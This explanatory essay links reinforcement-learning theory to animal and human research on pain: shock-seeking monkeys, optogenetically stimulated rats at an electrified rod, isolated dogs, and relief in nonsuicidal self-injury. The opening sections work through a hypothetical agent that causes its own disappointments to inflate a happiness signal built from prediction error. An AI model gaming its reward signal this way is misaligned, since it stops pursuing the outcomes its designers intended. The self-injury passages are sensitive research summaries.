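An agent rewarded for pleasant surprises might also seek setbacks, because disappointment lowers its expectations and makes them easier to exceed. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness as its prediction error, r + γ·V(next state) − V(present state), and pleasure as the reward itself. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) lists other systems that link happiness to positive prediction errors.

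Daswani and Leike illustrate the definition with an airline passenger who gets a free drink just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her future looks much worse, so overall she is unhappy. If she had already been sure the plane would crash, the announcement would change little and she would be happy about the drink. Low expectations can therefore make an agent happier. An agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good that world is.

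Daswani and Leike checked the definition against data from a smartphone game in which more than 17,000 people gambled and rated their happiness. The definition's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average. Adding up past rewards did about as well, at 0.59, and Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive.

If its expectations are fixed, an agent that maximises happiness has no reason to act differently from one that maximises reward. The prediction error has the same form as a shaped reward, with the agent's value estimate V as the potential. Over an episode, the discounted errors add up to the return minus the value the agent assigned to its starting state. A pessimistic agent gets a larger total, but its later actions can't increase that advantage.

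Extreme pessimism makes every step pleasant. If the worst possible reward is −1, γ is 0.9 and the agent values every state at −11, its error is always r + 1.1, which is at least 0.1. But as Daswani and Leike point out, an agent with fixed estimates like these would not act sensibly, because it also uses them to choose its actions. In another of their examples, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to move to a state that gives 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves and its happiness stays at 0, while a slightly optimistic one has one unhappy step and then many happy ones.

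The answer changes if the agent's expectations fall after a disappointment. Suppose a machine gives it 10 on every trial and it expects 10, so its errors are 0. It can also spoil a trial and get only 6, for an error of −4. If it corrects its expectation by half of each error, it expects 8 next time. Later rewards of 10 then bring errors of +2, +1, +0.5 and so on, which add up to 4 and cancel the disappointment. With γ = 0.9, these later errors count for less, so spoiling the trial lowers the agent's happiness by about 0.7.

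Now suppose the agent corrects its expectation by half the error after a disappointment but only by a quarter after a pleasant surprise. The recovery brings errors of +2, +1.5, +1.125 and so on, which add up to 8. Even with discounting, the agent gains about 1.5 in happiness by giving up 4 in reward. An agent that lowers its expectations faster than it raises them can therefore become happier by causing its own disappointments.

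An ordinary reinforcement learner does not gain by being hurt first, because it uses prediction errors to correct its estimates and does not seek them. Daswani and Leike say that an agent that tries to maximise its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner. The risk arises when a designer models joy as prediction error and then adds that joy to the reward.

### Learning from the end of pain

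Animals do not necessarily weight pain and relief equally. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that a strong feeling triggers an opposite one, which peaks only after the cause has gone. In their opponent-process theory, repetition weakens the first feeling and strengthens the second. Suppose a shock is worth −4 the first time and the relief one step later is worth +1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is −3.1. If after many repetitions the shock is worth −2 and the relief +3, the total is +0.7. The cap on homeostatic reward does not apply here because the relief can grow larger than the pain it follows.

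There is good evidence that the end of pain acts somewhat like a reward. Fruit flies avoid a smell that came just before an electric shock but approach one that came just after, and researchers have found similar effects in mice and rats. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* extends the result to colours. After eight training trials, flies approached a colour that had followed the shock. In rats, damage to the nucleus accumbens or loss of its dopamine supply eliminates this kind of learning.

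Andreatta, Mühlberger and colleagues (2010), in *A rift between implicit and explicit conditioned valence in human pain relief*, tested 101 people. One group repeatedly saw a simple shape just before a painful shock, and another saw it six seconds after the shock began, when the pain was already over. The researchers later measured how strongly people blinked at bursts of loud noise. The shape made the blink stronger if it had come before the shock, as a threat does, and weaker if it had come after, as pleasant things do. Yet both groups rated their shape as more unpleasant than before the training. The ratings may reflect what people knew, since they could say that the shape went with a shock.

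In these experiments, the end of pain made the accompanying smell, colour or shape attractive. The experiments do not show that any animal would accept the shock to get the relief. They are evidence that b is above zero, but an agent gains from hurting itself only if b·γᵏ is greater than a.

One comparison suggests that people usually learn faster about worsening pain than about relief. In *Acquisition learning is stronger for aversive than appetitive events*, healthy volunteers already in pain from capsaicin and heat learned which signals meant the pain would get worse and which meant it would ease. Their ratings of the signals for worse pain changed faster.

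The balance may shift later if the memory of pain fades faster than the memory of relief. Diegelmann, Preuschoff and colleagues (2013), in *Memory decay and susceptibility to amnesia dissociate punishment- from relief-learning*, found that flies' memory of a smell that signalled shock fell to half its strength within 75 minutes, while their memory of a smell that signalled relief stayed stable. If an agent stored the pain and relief of one event this way, it could begin with a = 1 and b = 0.7 and end with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7. With γ = 0.9 and relief on the next step, the cycle would then yield a net gain. This is speculative, because the flies learned about smells and could not choose to be shocked.

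### Relief and self-injury

Many people who injure themselves say they do it to feel better, and relief after pain is one possible reason it might work. In *The Nature of Pain Offset Relief in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury*, Joseph Franklin and colleagues gave painful shocks to 21 people who injured themselves and 21 who did not, and measured reflexes that reflect positive and negative emotion. They concluded that relief at the end of pain is a natural way for emotion to settle. *Research Explores Links Between Physical and Emotional Pain Relief*, from the Association for Psychological Science, also reports that people felt more positive and less negative emotion after a shock ended.

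The relief also occurs in people who do not injure themselves, so it is a poor explanation of why some people do and most don't. It may still help to explain why the behaviour continues once someone has started. If b is roughly the same for everyone, people who injure themselves must differ in some other way. They may give less weight to the pain, start out in greater distress, or lack other ways to feel better.

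Andreatta, Banaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Relief and blunted defensive conditioned responses in girls with non-suicidal self-injury behaviors*, found some support for the first possibility. They expected 28 girls who injured themselves to respond more strongly than 27 girls who did not to a shape that followed a shock, but the two groups responded similarly. However, the girls who injured themselves showed a weaker defensive reaction to a shape that came before the shock, although they rated the shock about as painful as the other girls did. This pattern corresponds to a lower a and the same b in the model.

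The finding warrants some caution because the shock lasted only a fifth of a second, the researchers did not control for depression, and they cite an earlier study that did find stronger relief in adolescents who self-injure. Repeated injury could also have caused the weaker reaction, although the reaction did not vary with the number of past episodes.

Differences in pain sensitivity suggest the same. *Augmented pain inhibition and higher integration of pain modulatory brain networks* reports that women who injured themselves began to feel pressure as painful at 463 kilopascals on average, compared with 356 for other women, and that one pain suppressed another more strongly in them. But *Offset Analgesia and Onset Hyperalgesia* (Fust, Kastrati and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for unusually effective pain suppression as inconsistent.

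Other studies raise doubts about whether relief from the pain improves people's mood. *The Dynamics of Pain During Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* used a smartphone app to record 143 episodes in daily life. Most people felt substantial pain, but it had eased only somewhat by the end of the episode, so there was little sudden relief to enjoy. In *Why Does Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Improve Mood*, researchers first put adults with a recent history of self-injury in a bad mood. Those who then gave themselves pain reported no overall improvement, while those given a mild distraction felt better.

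The person's distress before the injury may matter more than the pain that follows it. If an injury takes someone's mind off severe distress, they become more likely to repeat it because it removes something unpleasant, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Suppose distress adds 5 to a person's drive, and an injury lowers the distress to 1 while adding 3 of pain. Total drive falls from 5 to 4, so the person gains 1 immediately, even with equal weights and before any of the pain has eased. The gain stays within the cap because it comes out of the drive they started with. On this account, the person should prefer anything painless that lowers the distress as much, which would fit the result with distraction.

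Andreatta and colleagues (2026) recommend studying whether relief teaches people to repeat an action, because their experiment tested only what people learn about shapes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how distressed people are before the pain and how abruptly it stops. If relief from the pain is the reward, an abrupt end should make even people who were calm beforehand more likely to repeat the action.

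## When a painful event itself becomes the goal: training history, and wanting without liking

People who injure themselves to escape distress get something in exchange for the pain, but in two lines of animal research it is much harder to say what the animal gets. Squirrel monkeys kept pressing a lever that only gave them an electric shock, and the rats at the electrified rod kept going back to it. Both seem to have made a painful event their goal. The monkeys' pressing grew out of their earlier training. The rats had no such training, and their attraction to the rod depended on laser stimulation of their brains.

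### Monkeys that press a lever for a shock

The psychologist James McKearney reported a striking case in 1969. He trained three squirrel monkeys in three stages:

1. Each press postponed a shock of 5.2 milliamps, so the monkeys learned to press steadily.
2. Presses still postponed that shock, but the first press after every 10 minutes now produced one.
3. McKearney removed the postponed shocks. A monkey that pressed still got a shock about every 10 minutes, and a monkey that did nothing would get none.

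The monkeys kept pressing for dozens of sessions. They nearly stopped when McKearney left out the shocks and started again when he brought them back. They generally pressed more for stronger shocks, although a 10-milliamp shock disrupted pressing in the one monkey that received it.

These monkeys meet all three conditions for seeking a negative stimulus. They had worked to avoid the shock, they could now avoid it by sitting still, and they pressed the lever that produced it. Their pressing dropped sharply when the shock was gone, so they were not just putting up with it to get something else.

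Kelleher and Morse (1968), in *Schedules using noxious stimuli. III. Responding maintained with response-produced electric shocks*, had already found the effect in two monkeys that first learned to press for food. One monkey was on an 11-minute cycle, and every press in the last minute gave it a 12.6-milliamp shock. After the food stopped, it still pressed during the first ten minutes of each cycle but pressed less in the last minute. The other monkey pressed less when shocks came after 3 minutes, but kept pressing on the longer cycle even as the shocks grew stronger. Kelleher and Morse concluded that the same shock could maintain pressing or suppress it, depending on its schedule (the rule for which presses produce it).

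Barrett (1980), in *Behavioral Interactions Under Noxious Environments*, showed that the same shock could both maintain and suppress a monkey's pressing in one session. In one part, the first press after five minutes produced a 9-milliamp shock, and the monkey pressed at a high rate. In another part, the monkey was pressing for food, and getting the same shock on every 30th press suppressed its pressing. Barrett also notes that monkeys working for shocks pause and speed up over each interval just as they do for food, and that another researcher got similar results with cats.

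Barrett concludes that no event is a reward or a punishment in itself. An earlier report, Barrett (1977), gives less painful examples. Rats deprived of exercise drank more when drinking gave them access to a running wheel, while thirsty rats drank less when drinking forced them to run. Monkeys dependent on morphine would turn off an infusion that brought on withdrawal, but under other conditions they worked to receive it. The rats' behavior is easy to explain, because running was worth more to them when they had been deprived of it. The behavior of the monkeys that press for shocks is harder to explain, because they had not been deprived of shocks.

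### Old habits and safe periods

The monkeys may have been trying to avoid shocks, as McKearney had taught them. When presses stop postponing shocks, little changes for a monkey that presses all the time, because it still gets a shock only now and then. When the shocks stop altogether, it may notice that there is no longer anything to avoid.

Avoidance training cannot be the whole explanation, because Kelleher and Morse's monkeys had learned to press for food. Barrett agrees that it is unnecessary. The animal seems to need to be pressing at a high rate before the shocks can maintain the behavior, and researchers have produced that rate with food, with avoidance training, and by provoking the presses directly.

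Another possibility is that the shock signals safety. On McKearney's schedule, a monkey that had just received a shock could count on 10 minutes without another one. The shock might then bring relief, as the safety signals did for rats that could not escape their shocks. Malagodi, Gardner and colleagues (1981), in *Responding maintained under intermittent schedules of electric-shock presentation*, tested this with monkeys whose shock schedule alternated with a signalled two-minute period in which nothing happened. They tried to spoil the safety in four ways:

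- They added more and more shocks to the two-minute period.
- They shortened the shock interval, so that safe time made up less of the session.
- They used the same signal for both periods, so the monkey could not tell which one it was in.
- They made the monkey's presses bring on a signalled *unsafe* period.

The monkeys kept pressing well under all of these conditions. The last result is especially hard to reconcile with the safety explanation, because the monkeys were working to reach a period when they would get more shocks. Malagodi and colleagues concluded that the schedule controlled the behaviour. That fits the evidence but doesn't explain which feature of the schedule keeps a monkey pressing.

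### Punishing the pause

Shocks could speed up pressing by punishing long pauses. On an interval schedule, the first press after the interval ends produces a shock, and the interval is more likely to end during a long pause than a short one. Suppose half of a monkey's pauses last 1 second and half last 9 seconds. The monkey spends nine-tenths of its time in the long pauses, so about nine in ten shocks follow a long pause. If shocks make the monkey less likely to repeat what it just did, it will take shorter pauses and press faster. When every 30th press produces a shock instead, shocks follow long and short pauses equally often, so they don't favor faster pressing.

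Kelleher and Morse's results fit this idea. In the last minute of their cycle, every press produced a shock, however short the pause before the press, and the monkey pressed less.

Galbicka and Platt, in *Interresponse-time punishment*, tested the idea directly. Their monkeys pressed to postpone shocks, but presses could also produce them. In some conditions the chance of a shock rose with the length of the pause that had just ended. In others it rose with the length of a pause five presses earlier, so the monkeys got just as many shocks, but the latest pause didn't affect the chance of one. According to the abstract reprinted on the website Behaviorist Book Club, the monkeys pressed faster when the shock depended on the latest pause, and once presses no longer postponed shocks, they kept pressing only under that condition.

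Behaviorist Book Club also describes an experiment comparing an interval schedule with a ratio schedule, which delivers the shock after a set number of presses. The pauses just before a shock were longer on the interval schedule. Once the required number of presses no longer depended on what the monkey had done in the interval part of the session, only one of the three monkeys kept pressing in the ratio part.

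The same thing happens in rats that press for food. In *Paradoxical effects of shock*, Long (2009) found that rats pressed faster when a weak shock followed long pauses, and more slowly when it followed short ones. Strong shocks after long pauses slowed the rats down, perhaps because a strong shock punishes several presses and pauses at once. That might be why shocks of 10 milliamps disrupted one of McKearney's monkeys, although Kelleher and Morse's monkeys pressed for shocks of 12.6 milliamps.

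The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite results. Laurence, Hineline and Bersh (1994), as described in Behaviorist Book Club's *The puzzle of responding maintained by response-contingent shock*, first got four squirrel monkeys to press steadily for shocks on an interval schedule. They then made the shock depend on how the monkeys spaced their presses. When only presses spaced more widely than usual produced the shock, monkeys that wanted it should have slowed down, but these monkeys sped up. When only closely spaced presses produced the shock, monkeys that wanted it should have sped up, but these monkeys slowed down or stopped.

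So the shock was still a punishment, even though it kept the monkeys pressing. Another experiment suggests the same. Barrett and Spealman (1978), in *Behavior simultaneously maintained by both presentation and termination of noxious stimuli*, gave two monkeys one lever that produced shocks and another that switched the shock schedule off for a time. The monkeys pressed both, though an animal that simply enjoyed the shocks would have no reason to press the second.

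Laurence, Hineline and Bersh admit that the details of this control by punishment are not entirely clear. If shocks punish long pauses, that explains why a monkey presses quickly but not why it presses at all, because stopping for good, the longest possible pause, never ends in a shock.

### Rats that run into a shock

Rats can get stuck in a similar way. In 1964 Judson Brown and colleagues described self-punitive, or vicious-circle, behaviour. A rat first learns to run down an alley to escape a shock. The experimenter then turns off the shock in the start box, so the rat would be safe if it stayed there. If part of the alley is still electrified, the rat keeps running for longer than it would if the whole alley were safe.

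The usual explanation is fear. The start box frightens the rat because of its early training, and it runs to get away. On the way it gets a shock, which renews the fear, and at the far end it feels relief, which rewards the running. A rat in a harmless alley runs without getting a shock, so its fear fades and it stops running.

Some later results support this. When rats had to wait 18 minutes between trials, they soon stopped running, presumably because they had time to calm down. Changing the appearance of the start box or alley could also eliminate the effect, depending on where the change and the shock were. The effect does not occur in every rat, though. In a box where rats had to run from one side to the other, a shock in the middle kept most of them running but deterred a minority.

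An experiment with 48 rats makes relief look less important. In *Self-punitive responding by goal-shocked rats* (1971), half the animals received a half-second shock as soon as they entered the goal box, so they were running towards the shock instead of through it. Those that had learned to escape or avoid shocks ran faster than unpunished rats, and remained faster after 80 trials. Relief could explain this only if the goal box became a good place to be once the shock ended.

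Like the monkeys, these rats could have avoided every shock by doing nothing. Both had learned under conditions where doing nothing was dangerous, and they rarely found out that it had become safe.

### What a learning program would need

Below, we infer from the animal experiments what it would take for an artificial learner to do the same. Researchers have not found this in machines.

A hypothetical program can either press or wait. After avoidance training, it estimates that waiting is worth −5 and pressing −1. The designer then changes the task so that waiting is worth 0 and pressing is still worth −1. If the program always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will press forever, because it never waits and so never corrects the −5. If it corrects half of the error each time it waits, three waits would raise the estimate to −2.5, −1.25 and then −0.625, which is above the −1 for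 pressing. A program that waits at random once in every 100 choices would therefore start to prefer waiting after about 300 choices.

This program keeps pressing, as McKearney's monkeys did, but the monkeys nearly stopped when he removed the shocks. Removing the shocks from the program raises the value of pressing to 0, which favors pressing even more.

A program that chooses how long to pause before each press does better. Suppose the schedule is 10 minutes, or 600 seconds, and a shock costs s. A pause of T seconds then has about a T/600 chance of ending in a shock. As in Niv's model of vigour, hurrying costs effort, so let each press also cost 1/T. The average cost of a pause is

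s·T/600 + 1/T,

which is smallest when T = √(600/s). With a shock that costs 6, the program should press every 10 seconds. If the shock costs 24, it should press every 5 seconds. If there are no shocks, longer pauses are always better, so the program gradually stops. It therefore presses more for stronger shocks and gives up without them, as the monkeys did.

The program also gets stuck, because slightly longer pauses increase its average penalty even though never pressing would bring none. With a shock penalty of 6, the average is 0.2 for a 10-second pause and about 0.62 for a one-minute pause, and it keeps rising until a shock is certain at 10 minutes.

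The program's first mistake is to attribute each shock to the pause just before it. Counting shocks per hour would show that pauses of 5 and 50 seconds bring almost the same number, about six. Its second mistake is that it never tries doing nothing for long enough to learn that this is safe. It evaluates the shock correctly throughout, so the designer needs to change the program's experience rather than the negative value it assigns to pain.

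### Wanting, liking and learning

The rats at the rod had a different problem, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains by separating two things we usually mean by "reward". Liking is the pleasure that something gives when it arrives. Wanting, which Berridge also calls incentive salience, is the pull beforehand that makes the animal notice it, approach it and work to get it. Learning is a third process, by which the animal finds out what predicts what.

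Liking, wanting and learning normally go together. Someone who enjoys a cake learns where it came from and wants another. But the three depend on partly different brain systems. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge describes the circuit for liking as a network of small "hedonic hotspots" that is easily disrupted. The circuit for wanting is larger and more robust, and includes the brain's main dopamine pathways. Berridge suggests that this is one reason people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

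Wanting in this sense is also different from planning. A person may plan to go to the dentist without feeling drawn to go. Conversely, a person with an addiction may feel drawn to a drug they no longer enjoy and have decided to give up. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs make the wanting system over-sensitive while leaving liking largely unchanged.

An object that gave only pain would be a better test of this than addiction, because a drug usually gives some pleasure or at least relief.

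### The electrified rod

Warlow and colleagues used a virus to make cells in the central amygdala respond to the laser, and gave control rats a virus that left those cells unresponsive to it. Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the rod took up less than 2% of the chamber floor. Touching the rod gave a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamps, and the laser came on whenever the rat was within 2 centimetres of it.

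On average, the 16 rats with working stimulation took five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. The six control rats learned to keep away after one or two shocks. Most of the controls also kicked bedding over the rod for more than 10 seconds at a time, as rats do to defend themselves, but only one stimulated rat ever did. About two-thirds of the stimulated rats, but none of the controls, nibbled or chewed the rod on any given day, although this gave them shocks in the mouth.

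Further tests looked at how far the rats would go:

- An opaque block hid the rod. All five stimulated rats that faced it climbed over, about five times each in a session, and took 3.4 shocks on average. Five control rats crossed at most once and took none.
- Some rats had heard a particular sound whenever they were near the rod. In a different chamber, with no rod, they could poke their noses into a hole to hear it. The stimulated rats poked at least three times as often for this sound as for a sound from their home cage.
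- The laser came on near a rod that gave no shock. The stimulated rats touched it no more than the controls did, and never chewed it.
- The real rod gave shocks as usual, but the laser stayed off. Seven of eight stimulated rats cut their touches to less than half, and the rats began to bury the rod for the first time.

The same stimulation could also fix a rat's attention on something pleasant. Other rats chose between sugar and cocaine, only one of which came with the laser. They picked the one with the laser 87% of the time, while control rats split their choices about evenly.

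Nguyen and Berridge repeated the rod experiment with more animals and found a stronger effect. Their stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for the controls, even though the experimenters ended any session that reached 20 shocks. The average fell to two or three with the laser off, then rose to about 11 when the laser came back on the next day. Stimulating only the cells with the D1 dopamine receptor was enough to produce the effect. Stimulating either of two other kinds of cell did not produce it, although one of those tests used only four rats.

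### Does the shock still hurt?

Warlow and colleagues argue that the laser did not generally dull the pain, although the central amygdala helps to regulate it. They report that the stimulated rats flinched as often as the controls when they first touched the rod. In a standard fear experiment, where a tone came before an inescapable foot shock, the laser made the rats freeze more at the tone, whereas a painkiller should make them freeze less. The researchers allow that the laser may have numbed the mouths of a few rats that chewed the rod a lot.

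When the laser was off, the rats started avoiding the rod almost at once, so they had evidently learned that it hurt. This avoidance is better evidence than a flinch. It also distinguishes them from the rats in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026), where disturbing a dopamine-producing region during the first lessons left the animals insensitive to punishment for a long time afterwards. While the laser was on, the rod rats did not act on what they had learned.

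### Were the rats after the laser?

The rats may have accepted the shock to get the laser, but when Warlow and colleagues tested 19 rats from the rod experiments, only 4 would work for the laser alone, and these four were no more attracted to the rod than the others. In Nguyen and Berridge's experiment, about 60% of the rats would work for the laser alone, some of them more than 1,000 times in a session. Those rats took slightly more shocks than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. With groups of 4 to 12 rats, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

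The rats' response to the harmless rod is evidence that they did not touch the shock rod to get the laser. The harmless rod brought the same laser and no pain, so rats that wanted the laser should have preferred it, but the laser did not make them touch it any more often. Nguyen and Berridge also argue that a rat seeking the laser could have stood near the shock rod without touching it, and that none did this. This argument is much weaker, because the stimulated rats spent between a third and nearly half of each session within 2 centimetres of the rod, and each shock lasted only a moment. They therefore got most of their laser time without a shock, and some of the touches could have been accidents.

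### Attraction, or the loss of a deterrent?

Nguyen and Berridge conclude from a comparison with the harmless rod that the shocks added to the attraction. But the laser might have cancelled the deterrent effect of the shock without making the rod attractive. Stimulated rats touched the harmless rod 18 to 20 times in a session, whether or not the laser was on, and controls touched it about 25 times. The shock cut the controls' touches to fewer than two. With the laser on, stimulated rats touched the shock rod about 14 times, still less often than they touched the harmless one. The limit of 20 shocks makes these counts hard to compare, however.

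The other tests count against this reading. A rat that had merely stopped minding the shock would have no reason to chew the shock rod and leave the harmless one alone, or to work for the sound of the shock in an empty chamber. But the evidence from sound is weaker in Nguyen and Berridge's newer experiment. Their rats poked more on the day they could hear the shock sound, but about equally often at the working hole and a dead one, so they may have been excited by the sound without knowing how to get it. In a separate test, rats with D1 stimulation spent 571 seconds in a chamber that smelled like the rod's and 329 seconds in one that smelled of home, which is better evidence that they sought reminders of the rod.

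The barrier results also need careful interpretation, because Nguyen and Berridge's control rats climbed over the barrier about seven times per session, though they usually left the rod alone. The stimulated rats climbed over about 13 times and nearly always touched the rod. It would be useful to put the harmless rod behind the barrier and see whether stimulated rats climb as often to reach it.

The rats may have been attracted to the rod without wanting pain. Warlow and colleagues distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt". The rats sniffed the rod closely, and sometimes held a paw back for a moment, as if to avoid the shock, before touching it anyway. On this account, the rod had become attractive, as a lever does when it signals food, but the shock was just as unpleasant as before.

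Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, but Castro, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Central Nucleus of the Amygdala Encodes the Motivation to Pursue Ethanol*, give some independent support for the idea that the central amygdala helps to direct pursuit. They recorded single cells there while rats worked for alcohol, and found cells that responded to the cue, the lever press and the drinking. The study does not show that natural activity in this region could make an animal pursue pain.

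Nguyen and Berridge point to natural cases that may be related. Rat pups less than 10 days old come to prefer a smell that accompanies a shock, but by 21 days they avoid it. Rodents infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can become attracted to the smell of cat urine, which they normally avoid. These cases make it more plausible that a brain can make a repellent signal attractive without a laser, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

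### When pursuit and evaluation come apart

Many artificial agents also use separate modules for choosing and evaluating. In an actor-critic design, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how good the results will be. The critic's prediction errors normally train the actor, which keeps the actor's choices consistent with the critic's estimates. If something else also influences the actor, the actor can pursue outcomes that the critic scores as bad.

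What the agent then pursues depends on what the extra influence does. Suppose the evaluator gives a shock rod −4, a harmless rod 0 and sugar +4, and the pursuit module turns these values into a pull:

| What sets the pull | Shock rod | Harmless rod | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value alone | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| The value plus a bonus of 6 | +2 | +6 | +10 |
| The value, with pain ignored | 0 | 0 | +4 |
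| Twice the size of the value, with the sign ignored | +8 | 0 | +8 |

With the laser on, rats were drawn to the shock rod, pursued sugar more single-mindedly and took no extra interest in the harmless rod. Adding a fixed bonus would have made the harmless rod more attractive, and ignoring pain would have left the pull of sugar unchanged. Only the last rule matches all three results. It simplifies a proposal by Warlow and colleagues that the stimulation works together with the brain's own response to anything important, whether pleasant or painful.

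In the fear experiment, however, the laser strengthened avoidance. Warlow and colleagues suggest that whether the laser produces attraction or avoidance may depend on the situation. The foot shock was stronger, had no particular location and could not be avoided, whereas the rod stayed in one place and the rat could choose whether to touch it.

If an artificial agent has this fault, a larger penalty would strengthen its pull toward the shock rod. Raising the penalty from 4 to 6 would raise the pull from 8 to 12. More accurate learning would not help, because the agent already evaluates the rod correctly. This is an inference from the simple rule, and an experiment with shocks of different strengths could test whether it holds for rats.

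Experiencing safety would not cure such an agent, although it should cure the program that never stopped pressing. The rats spent more than half of most sessions away from the rod, where nothing hurt them. They had plenty of chances to learn that staying away was safe, but they still went back to the rod while the laser was on.

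## Growing up in isolation: pain that does not guide behaviour, and self-injury

The rats at the electrified rod had learned that it hurt, but some dogs raised in isolation behaved as if a burn hardly mattered. They put their noses into the flame of a match, drew back a few inches and walked into it again. An animal may return to a flame because pain has little effect on what it does next, so this behaviour doesn't show that the dogs enjoyed the burn.

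Offering animals a choice would distinguish a preference for pain from a failure to use the pain signal. An animal that prefers pain should pick a hot object over a similar cool one, while an animal that fails to use its pain signal should run into both about equally often. Most of the evidence from isolated dogs concerns pain that fails to guide behaviour. But monkeys that bite themselves and prisoners who harm themselves cause their own injuries, so we have to ask what they gain from doing so.

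### Two terriers in padded cages

In *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, Melzack (1954) describes raising two Scottish terriers, Sandy and Clipper, alone in closed cages at McGill University from the age of four weeks to eight months. Sponge rubber lined the cage edges and paper strips covered the floor, so the dogs had few chances to hurt themselves. Their brother Lochie grew up in a private home, and three other terriers had a normal upbringing in the laboratory.

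Melzack then tested all six dogs with shocks and other painful events:

| Test | Normal dogs | Clipper | Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of an enclosure's floor gives shocks | Avoided that half after four or five shocks on average | Did not lastingly avoid it in 50 shocks | Did not lastingly avoid it in 50 shocks |
| A moving toy car gives shocks | Avoided it after two shocks on average | Avoided it from about the 31st shock | Ran to a corner and turned his back on it from the 25th |
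| Pinches, blows and pin pricks | Yelped at the first and could not be tested again | Kept prancing near the experimenter | Kept prancing near the experimenter |

On the side of the floor that gave shocks, Sandy and Clipper squealed but stopped reacting by the sixth shock. Melzack raised the strength twice, and the same thing happened. At a very high strength they squealed every time but still did not keep to the safe side. With the toy car, Clipper sat and squealed through 12 shocks. He then began to dash about two feet away and rush straight back into the car, often getting several shocks in a row. He eventually learned to dodge it as precisely as the normal dogs. The two dogs also walked into lit matches ten or more times a day for five days.

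The evidence for a difference on the shocked floor is weaker than Melzack's reported significance level of 0.1% suggests. There are 15 ways to pick two dogs out of six, so if isolation had no effect, the two isolated dogs would still be the two slowest learners one time in 15.

A later report by Melzack, Parchesky and colleagues in *Cutaneous Sensory Mechanisms* describes ten Scottish terriers raised in isolation. When the experimenter touched their noses with a flaming match, seven made no attempt to escape beyond a reflex. Three of the seven kept poking their noses into the flame and sniffing at it as long as it was there. The needle had similarly little effect, but a strong electric shock made all the dogs wildly excited.

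The same researchers then raised beagles in isolation. One of the first two released ran into the wall of a test box every day for more than a month without any sign of pain. The other cut both hind paws to the bone and did not react.

The three terriers that repeatedly went back to sniff the flame came closest to seeking pain. But they had never seen a flame before, and its light and movement may have attracted them. If they would have sniffed a harmless light just as eagerly, the burn played no part in the attraction. The other dogs were not trying to get hurt when they crashed into a wall on the way to something else.

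### Why the burns had so little effect

The isolated dogs could evidently sense something, because they drew back from the flame by reflex and squealed at strong shocks. People can also sense pain without minding it. Melzack cites patients who said after a lobotomy, which cuts connections to the frontal lobes, that they still had their pain but it did not bother them.

Perhaps a dog has to learn what pain means. A normal puppy gets bitten and bumps into things, so it has many chances to connect pain with its causes. Clipper's progress with the toy car fits this idea. The results with matches fit it less well, because the dogs showed no sign of learning from 50 or more burns. Melzack also mentions people who are insensitive to pain but learn to avoid injury almost as well as anyone else. Unlike a caged dog, though, they can learn from warnings.

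In their later report, Melzack and his co-workers suggest that everything is equally new to a dog that has just left its cage, so a burn gets no more attention than the rest of the room. They call this the "confusion" hypothesis, and they found some support for it in a test that involved no pain. Two isolated beagles learned to choose a lit door over a dark one as easily as three normal dogs did. When the doors carried a white card and a black card instead, the isolated dogs' errors fell, rose sharply and then fell again. When the researchers switched which card was correct, the isolated dogs went on making errors for much longer than the normal dogs. The isolated dogs had seen patterns in their cages, so they probably had trouble picking out the right cue rather than seeing it.

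High arousal could also mean that a dog responds only to stronger pain, just as soldiers and athletes sometimes fail to notice serious injuries. The isolated beagles were excitable and at times spun rapidly in tight circles. Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural Effects of Differential Early Experience in the Dog*, recorded brain activity that they associated with extreme arousal in puppies after only one week of isolation, although their behavioural tests did not include pain. One of Melzack's normal beagles, Uncle, became as excitable as the isolated dogs partway through the card tests, and his errors rose to their level. This hints that arousal can cause errors even without isolation, but he was only one dog, and the errors may have caused the excitement.

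Explanations based on attention or arousal don't easily account for Melzack's first test, which he ran inside the isolation cages. The cages were familiar to Sandy and Clipper, so they should have been calm and attentive. Yet shocks that made the normal dogs squeal and jump only made these two more active. The comparison was not quite fair, because the normal dogs didn't know the cages and may have been frightened before the first shock. None of the six dogs learned to avoid the shocked side of the cage.

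Fuller thought that the trouble came from the sudden move out of isolation. On his account, as Fox and Stelzner describe it, isolated dogs recover slowly because an intense fear has to fade, not because they are slow to learn. One of Melzack's beagles fits this account. For 12 days it teetered at the edge of its cage and would not jump one foot to the floor. Then it fell out, and from that day it jumped whenever the door opened, even from five feet up. It learned this from one fall, so it was not a slow learner in general.

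Melzack's data favour a weakened response to pain over no aversion at all, since strong shocks upset every dog. The data do not separate the effects of attention from those of arousal, which Melzack and colleagues planned to do by giving the dogs sedatives and recording whether pain signals reached the brain stem normally. Learning must also play some part, because Clipper and Sandy each needed dozens of shocks to find a response to the car, and they settled on different ones.

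In rats, isolation had the opposite effect. Melzack raised 52 rats alone in narrow cages and 52 in groups in large ones, then taught them to choose a lit door over a dark one. When rats that had never been shocked before received a shock for each wrong choice, the isolated rats spent an average of 2,933 seconds on the task and the others 691. In small samples trained without shocks, the averages were 610 and 722 seconds, which was not a significant difference. So the isolated rats could learn, but the shocks disturbed them more. Melzack suggests that the rats raised in groups had learned from fights and bites how to deal with pain. A poor upbringing can therefore make an animal's response to pain either too strong or too weak.

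### Monkeys that bite themselves

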